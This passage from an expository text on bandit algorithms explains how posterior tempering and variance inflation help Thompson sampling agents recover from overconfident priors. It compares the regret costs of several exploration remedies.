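From then on, the agent can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or take an action that combines all the features in the direction opposite to the bias. It underestimates this action's value by an amount proportional to √d, but the spread of its draws does not grow with d. So it almost always does nothing, even when the action is worth taking, and gets no new information to correct its estimate. This can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with d, even if the rewards are less noisy than the agent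 assumes.

Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe inflation as giving the data less weight. A *tempered posterior* is proportional to

prior × (likelihood of the data)^α

with α between 0 and 1. For a single arm with normal rewards, the precision becomes 1/s² + αn/v, so each reward counts as a fraction α of a reward. If α is 0.1, an agent that starts in the wide case has a posterior standard deviation of 0.267 after 100 trials instead of 0.098. That is the uncertainty it would normally have after ten trials.

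In a linear bandit with d features, α should be about 1/d. The proof requires the agent to have a reasonable chance of drawing weights that make the best action look at least as good as it is. With 25 features, the estimate could put the best action's value about five posterior standard deviations too low. An ordinary posterior draw makes up for such an error about 3 times in 10 million. With α at 1/25, draws spread five times as widely and make up for it 16 per cent of the time.

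The extra spread also increases the regret bound by a factor of √d, to d^(3/2) × √T × ln T. Jaiswal and colleagues give a problem in which regret under this amount of tempering does grow at least like d^(3/2) × √T.

Some linear bandits don't need this protection. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove that ordinary Thompson sampling has regret of order d√T × ln T when the set of available actions is smoothly rounded, like a ball. A small change in the drawn weights then changes the action slightly, so the agent keeps learning even from draws that are not optimistic. The known failures of ordinary Thompson sampling depend on an action that gives no information, such as doing nothing. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) shows that the draws don't have to come from a true posterior, as long as they are usually close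 to the estimate but far enough from it often enough.

Tempering does not correct a prior that is too narrow, because it reduces the weight of the data but not of the prior. With an α of 0.1, the overconfident agent would need about 670 trials of B, instead of 67, to reverse its ranking of the arms. Multiplying the whole posterior variance by 25 would correct the starting uncertainty.

### What each remedy costs

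An agent can guard against overconfidence by inflating its variance, keeping a small chance of random picks, forgetting old data or checking its predictions. The table gives rough figures for the regret each remedy adds if B is worth 0.8 and the agent's posterior was right all along. Without any remedy, a good algorithm has a regret of about 138 over a million rounds.

| Remedy | Main protection | Extra regret |
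|---|---|---|
| Multiply the variance by 4 | Underestimated noise, correlated rewards | 360 |
| Random pick with probability 1/√t | Arms the agent would otherwise ignore | 200 |
| Reduce the weight of old data by 0.1% per round | Outdated or misleading early data | 12,000 |
| Check predictions over 100 trials of B | Wrong noise or prior variance | Up to 20, plus false alarms |

The first figure comes from a formula in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026), which shows that trials of a worse arm grow roughly in proportion to the variance multiplier. Inflating the variance also helps when the posterior is right because, like UCB, it keeps ordinary confidence intervals valid afterwards, even when several arms are equally good. This result requires the multiplier to grow with the length of the experiment, but it can grow as slowly as the user likes.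 Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration also gives some protection against underestimated noise.

A falling floor protects the agent less the faster it falls. If an otherwise greedy agent explores with probability 1/√t in round t, it takes about 4,500 rounds to make the 67 trials that the overconfident agent needs. A probability of 1/t adds only 1.4 to regret over a million rounds, but the agent would take about 10⁵⁸ rounds to make 67 trials. Both schedules satisfy Phan and colleagues' condition, but that condition guarantees only that the agent learns eventually.

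Forgetting old rewards helps when values drift, and it lets the agent recover from early bad luck because its uncertainty about an abandoned arm rises again. But if the weight of every past reward falls by 0.1 per cent per round, the agent never has more than the equivalent of 1,000 rewards to learn from. So in a stable problem, a Thompson sampling agent whose estimate of B stays at 0.8 would keep choosing B in about 6 per cent of rounds indefinitely. Forgetting also doesn't widen a narrow prior, so the agent would have to do that separately.

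A calibration check compares the agent's predictions with the rewards it receives. If rewards have twice the assumed standard deviation, about ten of them are usually enough to show it. A prior that is too narrow takes longer to detect, because a single reward from B has almost the same spread whether s is 0.5 or 0.1. Over 100 trials, the overconfident agent expects B's average reward to be within about 0.14 of 0.8 most of the time. If B is worth 1.3, the average will typically be 3.5 standard deviations from the prediction, which should happen by chance only about once in 2,500 times. The agent can then widen its posterior. But an agent that never tries B can't check its predictions about B, so it first needs a floor or some other source of trials.
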